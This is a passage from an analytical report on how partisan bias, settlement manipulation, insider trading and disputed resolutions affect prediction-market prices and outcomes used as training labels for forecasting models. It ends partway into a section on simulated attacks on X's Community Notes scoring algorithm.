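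A developer could instead measure how much money it would take to move the price, which past trades can't inflate. Standing orders can still distort this measure. On Election Day in 2012, Trader B's bids and offers made Intrade's price look unusually hard to move while also keeping it wrong. The developer would have to exclude the largest account's orders, but Kalshi doesn't publish the data needed to do that, and Polymarket publishes it only by wallet.

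## Whether partisan traders bias the price

If most traders support one party and bet on the result they hope for, they could push the price toward their candidate without trying to manipulate it. Critics made this argument in 2024, when prediction markets rated Donald Trump's chances higher than poll-based models did. They pointed out that the traders were mostly men, who favored Trump. Such a bias could do more damage to a model trained on prices than scattered manipulation, because it would favor the same party in every election.

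### A few traders who set the price

In 1992, Robert Forsythe and co-workers proposed an explanation of how a market can produce an accurate price when most of its traders are biased. They had studied a market on the 1988 presidential election that was open only to members of the University of Iowa. Many of its traders overestimated how widely others shared their views, yet the prices were accurate. The researchers' marginal-trader hypothesis holds that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price.

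Suppose a candidate's supporters would pay up to 70 cents for a contract that is worth 50. If unbiased traders offer to sell at 51 cents, the supporters buy at 51, and that becomes the market price. Traders' average opinion can be far too high without affecting the price, as long as the unbiased traders have enough money to keep selling.

Gruca and Rietz (2023), in *Peering into the Black Box*, looked for such traders among the 355 people who traded in Iowa's market on the 2020 presidential winner. They compared posted orders that others later accepted with orders that took the best available price. The posted orders set the price and were, on average, more rational and more profitable. A single trader kept the two candidates' prices consistent with each other, earning $186.52. But Gruca and Rietz could not divide people neatly into rational and irrational traders, because the same person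 often traded sensibly at one moment and badly at another.

### How an unrepresentative crowd could distort a price

Crane and Strumpf turn the critics' argument into a formula. They treat the price as the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each trader commits. If trader i commits λᵢ dollars and believes the probability is qᵢ, while the correct probability is q*, the error in the price is

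B = Σλᵢ(qᵢ − q*) / Σλᵢ.

The traders' age, sex and politics do not appear in this formula, so they matter only if they affect beliefs. In the version closest to the critics' argument, traders picture the electorate as more like themselves than it is. Let Δ be the money-weighted gap between the politics of traders and voters, and let ρ be the fraction of that gap that traders project onto the country. Then

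price error ≈ k × ρ × Δ,

where k measures how much a candidate's chance of winning depends on the expected vote. There is no error if traders resemble voters, or if their beliefs do not follow their politics.

A small ρ can still matter in a close race. If the average dollar comes from someone 20 points more Democratic than the country, and ρ is 0.1, traders overestimate the Democratic vote by two points. If each point of the vote changes the chance of winning by five points, the price is 10 points off.

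Under the formula, biased traders also have more influence than under the marginal-trader hypothesis, because they always move the price in proportion to their money. If casual traders supply 7 percent of the money and are wrong by 10 points, the price is wrong by 0.7 points.

### Kalshi's traders in 2024

Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymized records of its election trading from October 4, 2024, when it first listed election contracts, to Election Day. Purchases totaled $338 million. The traders were 86 percent male, and half were under 30, compared with a fifth of citizens of voting age. Weighted by trading volume, their home zip codes had voted 28 percent Republican on average, compared with 49 percent for the population. If the price had followed the politics of those zip codes, it would have favored Kamala Harris.

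Instead, 60 percent of the money went to Republican positions. This contrast is less striking than it looks because each side's share of the money depends on the price. When one person pays 57 cents for a Trump contract and another pays 43 cents for the opposite side, 57 percent of the money backs Trump, although each person holds one contract. Kalshi's price for Trump averaged about 57 cents in the last month, so the 60 percent largely restates the price and cannot show whether that price was right.

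Comparisons between traders are more informative. Crane and Strumpf count a trader from a zip code that voted 80 percent for Trump as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They compare the share of money each group put on Republican positions. The last column shows the difference.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Money on Republican positions | Partisan gap (points) |
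|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | 28% | 6.8 |
| 2–10 | 57% | 1.9% | 53% | 6.9 |
| 11–100 | 24% | 4.7% | 54% | 4.5 |
| More than 100 | 5% | 93% | 64% | −0.2 |

Casual traders from Republican areas bet more on Republicans, but this difference disappeared among traders with more than 100 trades, who supplied nearly all the volume. Crane and Strumpf conclude that the desire for profit, which is strongest among heavy traders, keeps political preferences out of the price.

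Of the money single-trade users put in the main presidential contracts, 73 percent was on Harris. Crane and Strumpf suggest that some of these users bet as a way of voting. But even the Republican-weighted group of single-trade users put only 32 percent of its election money on Republican positions, so local loyalty cannot be the main reason for the lean toward Harris. Sex doesn't explain it either, because single-trade men bet less on Republicans than single-trade women did.

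Another possibility is the favorite–longshot bias, the tendency of bettors to overpay for unlikely outcomes with large payouts. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports this bias on Kalshi, using data on more than 300,000 contracts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports that purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket lost 19 cents per dollar, though the margin of error includes zero. But Harris contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the month, so they were hardly longshots. The bias matters more for training labels on unlikely events, where prices may be too high regardless of party.

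### What the accuracy scores can show

Crane and Strumpf compared the markets with three poll-based models: Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist. They used the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, averaged over the last month of the campaign. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | National race | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
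| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 races) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The national scores contain little information about bias, because a market with a real Republican bias would have done just as well in 2024. Trump won, so each daily score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to Trump, and whoever gave him the highest probability did best. A forecaster who said 57 percent every day would have scored 0.185, the same as Kalshi. If Harris had won, that forecaster would have scored 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every day.

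Trump's victory is weak evidence that his true chance was 57 percent rather than 50 percent, because a win is only 1.14 times as likely at the higher figure. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent results would, because the same national swing affected all of them and Trump won every one. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the state and Senate results are largely one outcome. The Senate results were somewhat more varied, and Kalshi was only slightly more accurate than FiveThirtyEight on those races.

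In the House races, Kalshi's forecasts were better than FiveThirtyEight's in only four of the 24 districts. Kalshi had opened these markets six days before the election, and they drew a total of $236,000, about $10,000 each. Crane and Strumpf think that with so little money in the markets, traders had too little reason to correct the prices, but they caution that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

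Low trading volume doesn't always mean a price is inaccurate. *Building the truth machine*, an essay on prediction markets, reports that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell a political contract typically exceeds 20 percent of the price. It adds that a market can also be quiet because its price is already right and nobody can profit by changing it. A developer therefore can't tell from volume alone whether traders are neglecting a market or have already priced it correctly.

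Markets did not consistently beat polls in 2026, despite heavier trading. Trading on congressional races rose from $379 million in the 2024 cycle to $1.9 billion, according to Radde's figures. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the midterm race. They did better near Election Day, when forecasts and polls had become stale. Markets had already missed results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin that year, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). Neither these misses nor Trump's victory is enough to show whether the markets had a partisan bias.

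Detecting a small bias from results takes many elections. With prices near 50 percent, a two-point bias toward one party would exceed the usual 95 percent margin of error only after about 2,400 independent races, and a five-point bias after almost 400. *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (Zitzewitz 2026) examines returns on election bets from 1880 to 2025, a much longer record than Crane and Strumpf use. As they summarize its findings, neither left-leaning nor right-leaning candidates were overpriced. This is better evidence on average bias than anything from 2024 alone. But the period includes only 37 presidential elections, whose winners alone would leave a margin of error of up to 16 points, so the strength of the finding depends on the other races and prices in the data. Zitzewitz also has no information about individual traders, so his results cannot show why the prices were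 unbiased.

### Heavy traders who had an opinion

The case for Kalshi's price therefore depends mostly on how its traders behave, particularly the heavy traders. Crane and Strumpf call traders two-sided if at least 10 percent of their money in the main presidential contracts went to the side they backed less. Two-sided traders supplied about four fifths of the heavy traders' volume and showed no partisan gap. Many were presumably market makers, who profit from the difference between buying and selling prices and need no view on who will win.

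The other heavy traders bet almost entirely on one candidate, and their bets did follow local politics. The gap was 4.8 points by the weighting method, and 20 points between zip codes that had voted more than 75 percent Republican and those below 25 percent. The corresponding gap among one-sided traders with fewer trades was 31 to 37 points, so partisanship was weaker among heavy traders but still present.

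These traders' effect on the price is unclear because volume is a poor measure of influence. A market maker who sees many more buyers than sellers usually raises the price, whatever the buyers' reasons. If Kalshi's market makers did this, the one-sided traders had more influence than their one-fifth share of the volume suggests.

Crane and Strumpf reply that the two-sided traders paid fair prices. The prices these traders paid implied that they would win 51.4 percent of the time, and they won 50.7 percent. But someone who bets equally on both sides will pass this test at almost any price. A person who buys a Trump contract for 60 cents and the opposing contract for 40 cents pays a dollar and gets a dollar back, whether Trump's real chance was 60 percent or 45 percent.

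Home zip codes are also a weak guide to a person's politics, because a rich trader in Manhattan may vote differently from the neighbors. Crane and Strumpf found in PredictIt's records that the share of users registered as Republicans closely matched the local vote, which suggests that the method works for ordinary users. The match is weaker evidence that the method works for a few hundred heavy traders concentrated in big cities.

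The estimate for heavy traders is imprecise as well. The gap between strongly Republican and strongly Democratic zip codes was −2.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Only 441 heavy traders lived in the strongly Republican areas. A moderate partisan gap could therefore have gone undetected.

Finally, Kalshi supplied the records and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. This is no reason to dismiss the results, some of which, such as the House scores, are unflattering to Kalshi. But other researchers can't repeat the analysis from public data.

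### What a cap on stakes does

PredictIt, a small research-oriented exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract, so Crane and Strumpf could study a market where nobody could supply most of the money. For 2016, they knew some traders' party registration and did not need to infer it from zip codes. Registered Republicans put 58 percent of their shares on Trump, compared with 36 percent for registered Democrats.

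This 22-point gap is much larger than the near-zero gap among Kalshi's heavy traders, as Crane and Strumpf's theory predicts. It is no larger than the gaps among Kalshi's casual traders in strongly partisan zip codes. PredictIt's traders seem to have behaved like ordinary small bettors, with no group of heavy traders large enough to outweigh them. The comparison rests on only 178 Democrats and 61 Republicans out of 962 traders. Donors to Hillary Clinton, however, bet more on Trump than otherwise similar traders did. Crane and Strumpf suggest that they were insuring themselves against disappointment.

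In *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), David Rothschild argued that PredictIt's cap keeps a very confident trader from correcting a biased market, so the price can end up closer to the average trader's view. Zitzewitz (2026), in *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*, also studies PredictIt as a case of limits to arbitrage, the obstacles that keep traders from profiting by correcting a wrong price.

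Crane and Strumpf's weighted average shows why a cap can help or harm. Suppose 900 casual traders stake $200 each and believe a candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning. In the first two rows of the table, they are wrong, and ten experts with $50,000 each know the chance is 60 percent. In the last two rows, the casual traders are right, and one manipulator with $500,000 trades as if the chance were 90 percent.

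| Situation | Correct price | Price without a cap | Price with an $850 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual traders alone | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten experts join them | 60 | 57.4 | 50.5 |
| Casual traders alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One manipulator joins them | 50 | 79.4 | 50.2 |

The cap nearly eliminates the influence of both the manipulator and the experts. Which effect matters more depends on whether a market is more likely to attract a rich manipulator or a biased crowd. A manipulator could also evade the cap with Sybil accounts, while honest experts would presumably obey it. To stake the $6.9 million that one trader lost on Intrade in 2012, someone on PredictIt would have needed about 4,000 accounts, each betting the maximum both against Obama and for Romney. Opening that many accounts would be difficult on an exchange that checks identities.

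The Iowa market limits each trader's total investment to $500. According to Gruca and Rietz, one trader placed 18 orders there on October 15, 2020, for a combined 16.7 million contracts on a Democratic win. Only 637 contracts changed hands, for about $512, and the price rose from 78 to 85 cents. Within two hours, other traders were offering contracts for less than 78 cents. The limit keeps even a rich trader's purchases small, but it also keeps the market so small that $512 can move the price by seven cents.

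Fees as well as the cap contributed to PredictIt's errors. Sethi (2016) noted that the prices for each party's chance of winning the 2016 presidential election added up to 108 percent. Betting against all three listed outcomes cost $1.96 and was sure to pay $2.00, but fees made the trade unattractive. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, Trump's price on PredictIt averaged 53 percent, between the models' 50 to 51 percent and the uncapped markets' 57 to 60 percent. Both the cap and the fees could have held the price down.

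A market can still be biased after the cap is removed. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* argues that markets on the 2020 presidential election showed clear signs of irrationality and bias despite having many participants.

### Stake size on Polymarket

Unlike Kalshi's data, Polymarket's does not include home zip codes, but its public records show what else each wallet traded. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, selected wallets that in September 2024 bet only on Trump to win or only on Harris. They compared the largest 5 percent of buyers, who spent at least $2,788, with the smallest 5 percent, who spent at most $1.09. They then looked at how these wallets divided their October trading among other subjects, such as sports and cryptocurrency.

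Large Trump and Harris buyers traded more alike than small ones did. On one measure of difference, where zero means identical, the two groups of large buyers were 0.24 apart and the two groups of small buyers 0.46. All six measures showed the same tendency, but after correction for multiple tests, the two that weighted wallets by money were not statistically significant, while the other four were.

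Hosseinzadeh and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with people indulging their political preferences less when more money is at stake. The finding is only indirectly relevant to price bias, because two people who both trade football and Bitcoin contracts can still be badly wrong about an election in opposite directions. Someone who spends a dollar may also just be trying out the site. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues caution that an election purchase does not establish the buyer's party or motive.

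### Why a lack of partisan bias does not rule out manipulation

Even if party loyalty had no effect on Kalshi's price, one determined trader could still have distorted it. Crane and Strumpf tested whether bets followed the politics of traders' home areas, but a single trader pushing the price for private reasons creates no pattern across zip codes. If that trader traded often and sometimes sold to disguise the manipulation, Crane and Strumpf would probably count them among the two-sided heavy traders, whose volume they treat as a protection against bias.

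A market's dependence on a few heavy traders may increase the risk of a biased price. Users with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2 percent of Kalshi's election traders, or roughly 400 accounts, but supplied 79 percent of the volume. If one of them traded on a false valuation, that trader could outweigh thousands of small partisans.

The distortion could also come from another exchange. Kalshi's price closely followed those on Polymarket, Betfair and the British bookmakers, and Crane and Strumpf can't tell where the price originated. During that month, the French trader on Polymarket built a position reported at more than $30 million, and Trump's price there averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. If he had been a manipulator, other traders would have spread part of his effect to Kalshi without showing a partisan pattern in their own bets. A developer who averaged the two prices would then have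 reduced his influence by less than half, because Kalshi's price would already have included part of it.

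## Interference with how a market question is settled

A developer who trains a model on final outcomes avoids false prices, such as Intrade's on Election Day in 2012. But a developer with thousands of questions will usually take each outcome from the market's own settlement, in which everyone who holds a contract has a financial interest.

Traders can profit by correcting a false price but not a false settlement, because the settlement determines who gets paid. Causing a false settlement can also be profitable, so an attacker doesn't need a political motive. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. Once the true answer becomes clear, contracts on the losing side trade near zero, so an attacker can buy them and then try to get the wrong answer accepted. At two cents each, $20,000 buys a million contracts, which would pay $1 million if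 the attack succeeded.

A wrong settlement also moves a label much further than typical price manipulation does, from 0 to 100 percent or the reverse. Suppose a type of event happens 10 percent of the time, and interference turns one in twenty true "no" outcomes into "yes". The best forecast for a model trained on those outcomes rises from 10 to 14.5 percent. Training on prices doesn't fully avoid the problem, because traders earn money by predicting the official answer, even when they expect it to be wrong.

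### A Bitcoin price that traders could push

Some contracts settle on a number that traders can move. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which launched in February 2026, pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price ends the five minutes at or above where it started. Until August, Polymarket used a single reading at the close from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines 16,073 of these contracts over eight weeks, together with Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

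After Polymarket launched these contracts, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was near even odds and a small push could decide it. In those windows, Bitcoin's price reversed about a quarter of its final move within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have tended to last.

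Dai and colleagues then flagged the 10 percent of windows in which the final trading was most lopsided compared with the rest of the window. When this trading went against a side that Polymarket priced at 90 percent or more, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in ordinary windows. These figures show that late trading decided many bets, but not why people traded, since a large honest order would also have moved the price. The pattern of the bursts is better evidence of intent, because they began when the contract did, clustered where they could change the result, and partly reversed afterward.

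In the flagged windows, 821 wallets gained $8.2 million on Polymarket, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The same wallets roughly broke even the rest of the time. Luck could explain some of this contrast, because Dai and colleagues selected wallets that had made at least $2,000 in flagged windows, and traders who were merely lucky there would also have had ordinary results elsewhere. The $8.2 million also doesn't account for Polymarket's fees or any cost of pushing prices on Binance, so it only roughly measures the profit from manipulation.

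The pattern was much weaker in Polymarket's 15-minute contracts, where the imbalance rose by about 7 percent and the price did not reverse. The model in the paper explains why a longer window helps. Informed traders place a share π of the orders and always trade toward Bitcoin's true value, while the rest buy or sell at random. After an even number n of orders, a final push is worthwhile only if buys and sells are exactly balanced. The chance of that is

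n! / ((n/2)!)² × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2).

If informed traders place a fifth of the orders, the chance is 48 percent after two orders, 20 percent after ten and 4 percent after fifty. The manipulator can still move the price at the end of a long window, but by then the price is rarely close enough to the starting level for the push to matter.

In August 2026, about a month after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, soon fixed at the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. In the 79 days before the change, when late trading ran heavily against a side priced at 90 percent or more, that side lost 27 percent of the time. In 79 days afterward, it lost 2.5 percent of the time, close to the 2.0 percent in ordinary windows. The 921 wallets that met the profit test before the change made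 $7.4 million in flagged windows before it and $8,000 afterward. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because wallets chosen for their past profits include some that were just lucky, so the drop in how often the favored side lost is more convincing evidence.

Combining many exchanges did not protect the price, because traders who profit from gaps between exchanges keep prices across them within a few hundredths of a percent of each other. A push on Binance therefore soon showed up elsewhere. This was enough to change the result because Bitcoin typically moved by less than a tenth of a percent in five minutes.

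A model trained on these outcomes would probably not have learned a bias toward "up" or "down". The pushes went for and against the favored side about equally often, so they would mostly have made the results noisier. The labels were also correct under the contract's terms, because Bitcoin's price did close higher or lower as recorded, whereas in other markets the official answer was factually wrong.

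### An edited map and threats to a reporter

In November 2025, Polymarket traders bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th, according to investingLive (2025). The market's rules, which the site Struct reproduces, named one piece of evidence, a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. If the map showed any part of a certain intersection in red by the deadline, the answer was "yes", even if Russia later lost the intersection.

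Responsible Statecraft, citing 404 Media, reports that just before the market settled, someone at the institute edited the map to show a Russian advance for which there was no other evidence. Polymarket paid the winners, and the edit was gone by the next morning. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute called the edit unauthorized and apologized, but didn't mention the bet. It later removed a researcher from its staff page. The timing strongly suggests a connection with the bet but doesn't prove one.

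The edit lasted hours, but its effect on the market was permanent because later changes didn't count under the rules. Other markets besides Myrnohrad also depended on this map. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* cites a count of about 97 active bets on the war that month, with nearly $97 million in trading, and reports that several named the institute's map as their primary source.

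In March 2026, bettors threatened a journalist to try to make him change a report that their bets depended on. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had written a short post saying that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Jerusalem on March 10. A Polymarket contract paid out if Iran struck Israel that day, but an intercepted missile would not count, so the outcome came to depend on his description of the impact. Calcalist reported the amount at stake in *How a $14 million Polymarket bet turned an Israeli war reporter into a target*.

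One message to Fabian read, "You have 90 minutes left to update the lie," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In an account quoted by Fox News (2026), Fabian said that an acquaintance of another journalist had bet on the market and offered that journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Fabian made the threats public in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts and would give their details to the authorities, according to Gambling Update's *Polymarket bettors tried to make a reporter change his story* (2026).

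It is encouraging that Fabian resisted and told the public, but a developer can't count on hearing about a reporter who gives in or takes the money. A reporter also has much less at stake in the exact wording of a minor post than the bettors do, so a small correction is easy to ask for.

### Disputes decided by token holders

Kalshi's own staff decide how its markets settle. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. A challenge can restart the process or send the question to a vote by holders of UMA, a digital token. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes in Polymarket's records against 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1 percent. More than half of the challenges Liu and colleagues examined arose because someone had proposed an answer too early, usually an innocent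 mistake.

In March 2025, the token holders' vote, which is supposed to correct such mistakes, confirmed one. The Polymarket market, with about $7 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Someone proposed "yes" although the two countries had reached no agreement, others challenged the proposal, and the token holders upheld it. Polymarket conceded that the market had settled too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" that called for refunds, according to CryptoNewz (2025).

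Many users blamed a single large holder. ForkLog (2025) relays a report that one person cast five million tokens, a quarter of all the votes, through three accounts. That was not a majority, so other voters must have supported the same answer. They might have done so without being convinced. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, explains that the system rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, not for being right. This usually works because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on, but voters who see a large holder back a false answer early may be afraid to vote against it. Another news report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, notes that nobody seemed to have made much money from the outcome, so the ruling may not have been the result of a planned attack.

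A larger dispute that summer was over the meaning of "suit". Traders bet $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one before July. After he appeared in an outfit that many news outlets called a suit, someone proposed "yes" as the answer. Token holders rejected it, and the market settled as "no" on July 8. In the last of three votes, 93 percent supported "no", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

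Some losing traders accused large token holders of manipulation. But The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that voters had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, so they were at least consistent. We can learn little from the size of the majority, since voters gain by joining it. A developer could look up the right answer in the minerals case and correct the label, but the suit case may have no right answer, and a model trained on the ruling would learn only how these voters define a suit.

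Voting power is concentrated, and many voters also bet. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets held 45.6 percent of the votes, and the largest 13 held more than 65 percent, enough to pass a ruling. A 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, as The Defiant (2026) summarizes it, linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the answer. This is a clear conflict of interest, but these figures don't show how many rulings it changed, because a voter with a small stake may not have affected the result.

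Rules can also change while people are betting. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications of market rules, most of them issued after the question opened but before anyone proposed an answer. In 2026, token holders upheld "no" in an $85 million market on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, one trader who said he had lost $500,000 complained that Polymarket changed the rules and that the voters then had to follow them. A clarification may well be fair, but a developer who trains a model on the original wording and the final ruling could be giving it the answer to a different question.

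Liu and colleagues propose to make false votes unprofitable. Voters would put money at risk, and anyone could pay to have a trusted reviewer check the result. If the reviewer found it wrong, those who had voted for it would lose their stake, which would compensate the traders they had harmed. The stake needed to control the vote must be at least as large as the possible gain. If $5 million depends on the answer and 65 percent of the votes can pass it, voters must put up at least $7.7 million in total. In a simulation based on past disputes, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99 percent of the markets that the system accepted, under the paper's middle assumption about the cost of checking evidence. The design would have helped more with the minerals deal than with the suit, and it depends on a reviewer whom everyone trusts.

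### People who know or control the outcome

Some traders can profit without a false ruling because they know the true answer in advance. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked for such traders among longshot bets, which it defines as purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at 35 cents or less. These prices imply at most a 35 percent chance of winning. Across all of Polymarket, 14 percent of these bets won, compared with 25 percent in political markets and 52 percent in markets on military action.

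The bets behind the 52 percent were not independent. Before the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, eight wallets placed 19 longshot bets on markets with different deadlines, and a single attack made all 19 win, for a profit of $1.8 million. A few surprise attacks could therefore account for much of the total. Some winners may also have reacted quickly to news of the event, since the group measured time back from when a market settled, not from when the event occurred. The evidence from the Iran case is stronger because the group excluded bets placed after the strike.

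Prosecutors have brought charges in a few cases. A US special forces soldier who took part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is accused of using classified information to win more than $400,000, according to Orato's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people's misery* (2026). The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's follow-up study, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. Sen's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that these wallets allegedly made $8 million.

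Insider betting can make a price more accurate, even if it is unfair to other traders. If insiders raise the price of an attack from 10 to 30 cents and the attack happens, the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.49. Other traders can speed this up, because Polymarket's trades are public and, as Szakonyi and Hornsby note in *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, people copy suspected insiders in real time. The benefit is smaller for training, because a model that reads only public news can't know what the insiders knew. Their trades move the label away from the best estimate the model could have made and closer to the outcome itself. This needn't create a bias, but it removes some of the advantage that prices have over outcomes.

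A person who can decide the outcome causes a different problem. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a senator says a certain word in a speech costs five cents. The senator could buy 10,000 contracts for $500, say the word and collect $10,000. The label would be correct, but the senator would have said the word because the contract was cheap, so the question would test whether a model could guess who was betting. A model that reasoned soundly from the senator's past speeches and answered 5 percent would lose marks.

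There is little sign that this is common among large bets. In markets that depend on one politician's personal choices, only 15 percent of longshot bets won, although the sample had just 422 bets and excluded those under $2,500. Organizations can face the same temptation. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would open its US exchange by the end of 2025, which was Polymarket's own decision. The company then opened it to a small group of testers, and whether that counted was put to a vote of token holders, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

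A price may influence an event even when nobody involved has placed a bet. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that donors and party leaders respond to a candidate's odds, especially when a change in the odds lasts. The evidence for such effects is mixed, and for most questions they are probably weaker than the effect of a direct financial interest.

### Which questions are most exposed

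Questions are riskiest when a small, easy act can decide a large payout. Some contracts depend on one reading of a price, one shade on a map or one person's choice of words. Others depend on a small group's secret decision, such as a military strike, though the main danger there is inside knowledge rather than a false label. National elections are much safer because millions of people determine the result and many officials and journalists check the count.

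Longer windows help in several of these cases. If the Myrnohrad market had required the map to show Russian control for three consecutive days, an edit that vanished by morning would not have counted. Longer windows also reduce the reward for knowing or choosing the exact date of an event. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that "yes" cost 10 cents on average when the question covered a single day and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. A winning $1,000 bet therefore earned about $9,000 in the single-day markets and $1,325 in the longer ones. But any deadline can still lead to disputes. In March 2026, Polymarket delayed payment on a $115 million contract about Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, while traders argued over whether he was "out" by February 28, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's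 Time of Death Debated* (2026).

Using several sources to settle a market protects it only if the sources are independent. If three sources each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority is wrong 5 percent of the time. Bitcoin exchanges follow each other's prices within seconds, and news sites often repeat a single reporter's account, so adding more of either may achieve little. Two maps drawn by separate teams would be a better check, provided that the rules require both to agree. Even independent sources don't stop someone who can cause the event, and adding sources creates more disagreements, which on Polymarket can end in a token vote.

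Unlike traders, a developer does not have to accept the official ruling. Leaving out every disputed question would remove only about 1 percent of the data at the rate Nechepurenko found, although errors that nobody challenged would remain. The developer can also recheck the answers some months later. Such a check would have found that the false advance on Myrnohrad was gone from the map and that Ukraine had not agreed to the mineral deal by the end of March. For a question like the one about Zelensky's suit, rechecking would only replace the token holders' judgment with the developer's, so it is better to leave the question out.

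## Simulated attacks on the Community Notes algorithm

A Community Notes score can't be checked against a later outcome, but X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, with a 48-hour delay. Researchers can therefore run the algorithm on their own computers, add false ratings and see how the scores change.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated raters and notes to measure how many hostile raters it takes to keep good notes hidden. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite attack, using X's real ratings to calculate how few extra ratings would get a weak note shown.

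### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts a "Helpful" rating as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the average level of all ratings on the platform, about 0.17 in X's data.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who marks almost everything "Helpful".
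- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's approval that the other terms don't explain.
- f_u × f_n is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. It is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm's only data are the ratings, with no labels for who is liberal or conservative. It estimates everything else together, choosing the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. It estimates each viewpoint from who tends to agree with whom. The result usually corresponds to political orientation, but which side gets the plus sign and which gets the minus sign is arbitrary.

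X shows a note if its intercept is above about 0.40. In the version that Truong and colleagues tested, the note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In January 2025, only 7.9 percent of the 1.85 million notes had "Helpful" status, and 88 percent were still waiting for more ratings.

The algorithm also penalizes large values, which limits how much a few ratings can change its estimates. The penalty weight is 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for viewpoints, so when either could explain a note's popularity, the algorithm tends to attribute it to viewpoint.

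### Fitting a line to the ratings

If the raters' leniency and viewpoints are taken as known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. If every rater has a typical leniency of 0.17, subtracting that and the average, also 0.17, leaves a "Helpful" rating worth 0.66 and a "Not Helpful" rating worth −0.34. The line is the best fit to these values when they are plotted against the raters' viewpoints. Its slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height where the rater's viewpoint is zero is the note intercept.

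In the examples below, one camp has a viewpoint of −0.5 and the other +0.5. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of ratings.

| Ratings on the note | Slope | Note intercept | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "Helpful" from each camp | 0 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Ten "Helpful" from one camp, ten "Not Helpful" from the other | −0.89 | 0.14 | No |
| Ten "Helpful" from the −0.5 camp only | −0.69 | 0.28 | No |
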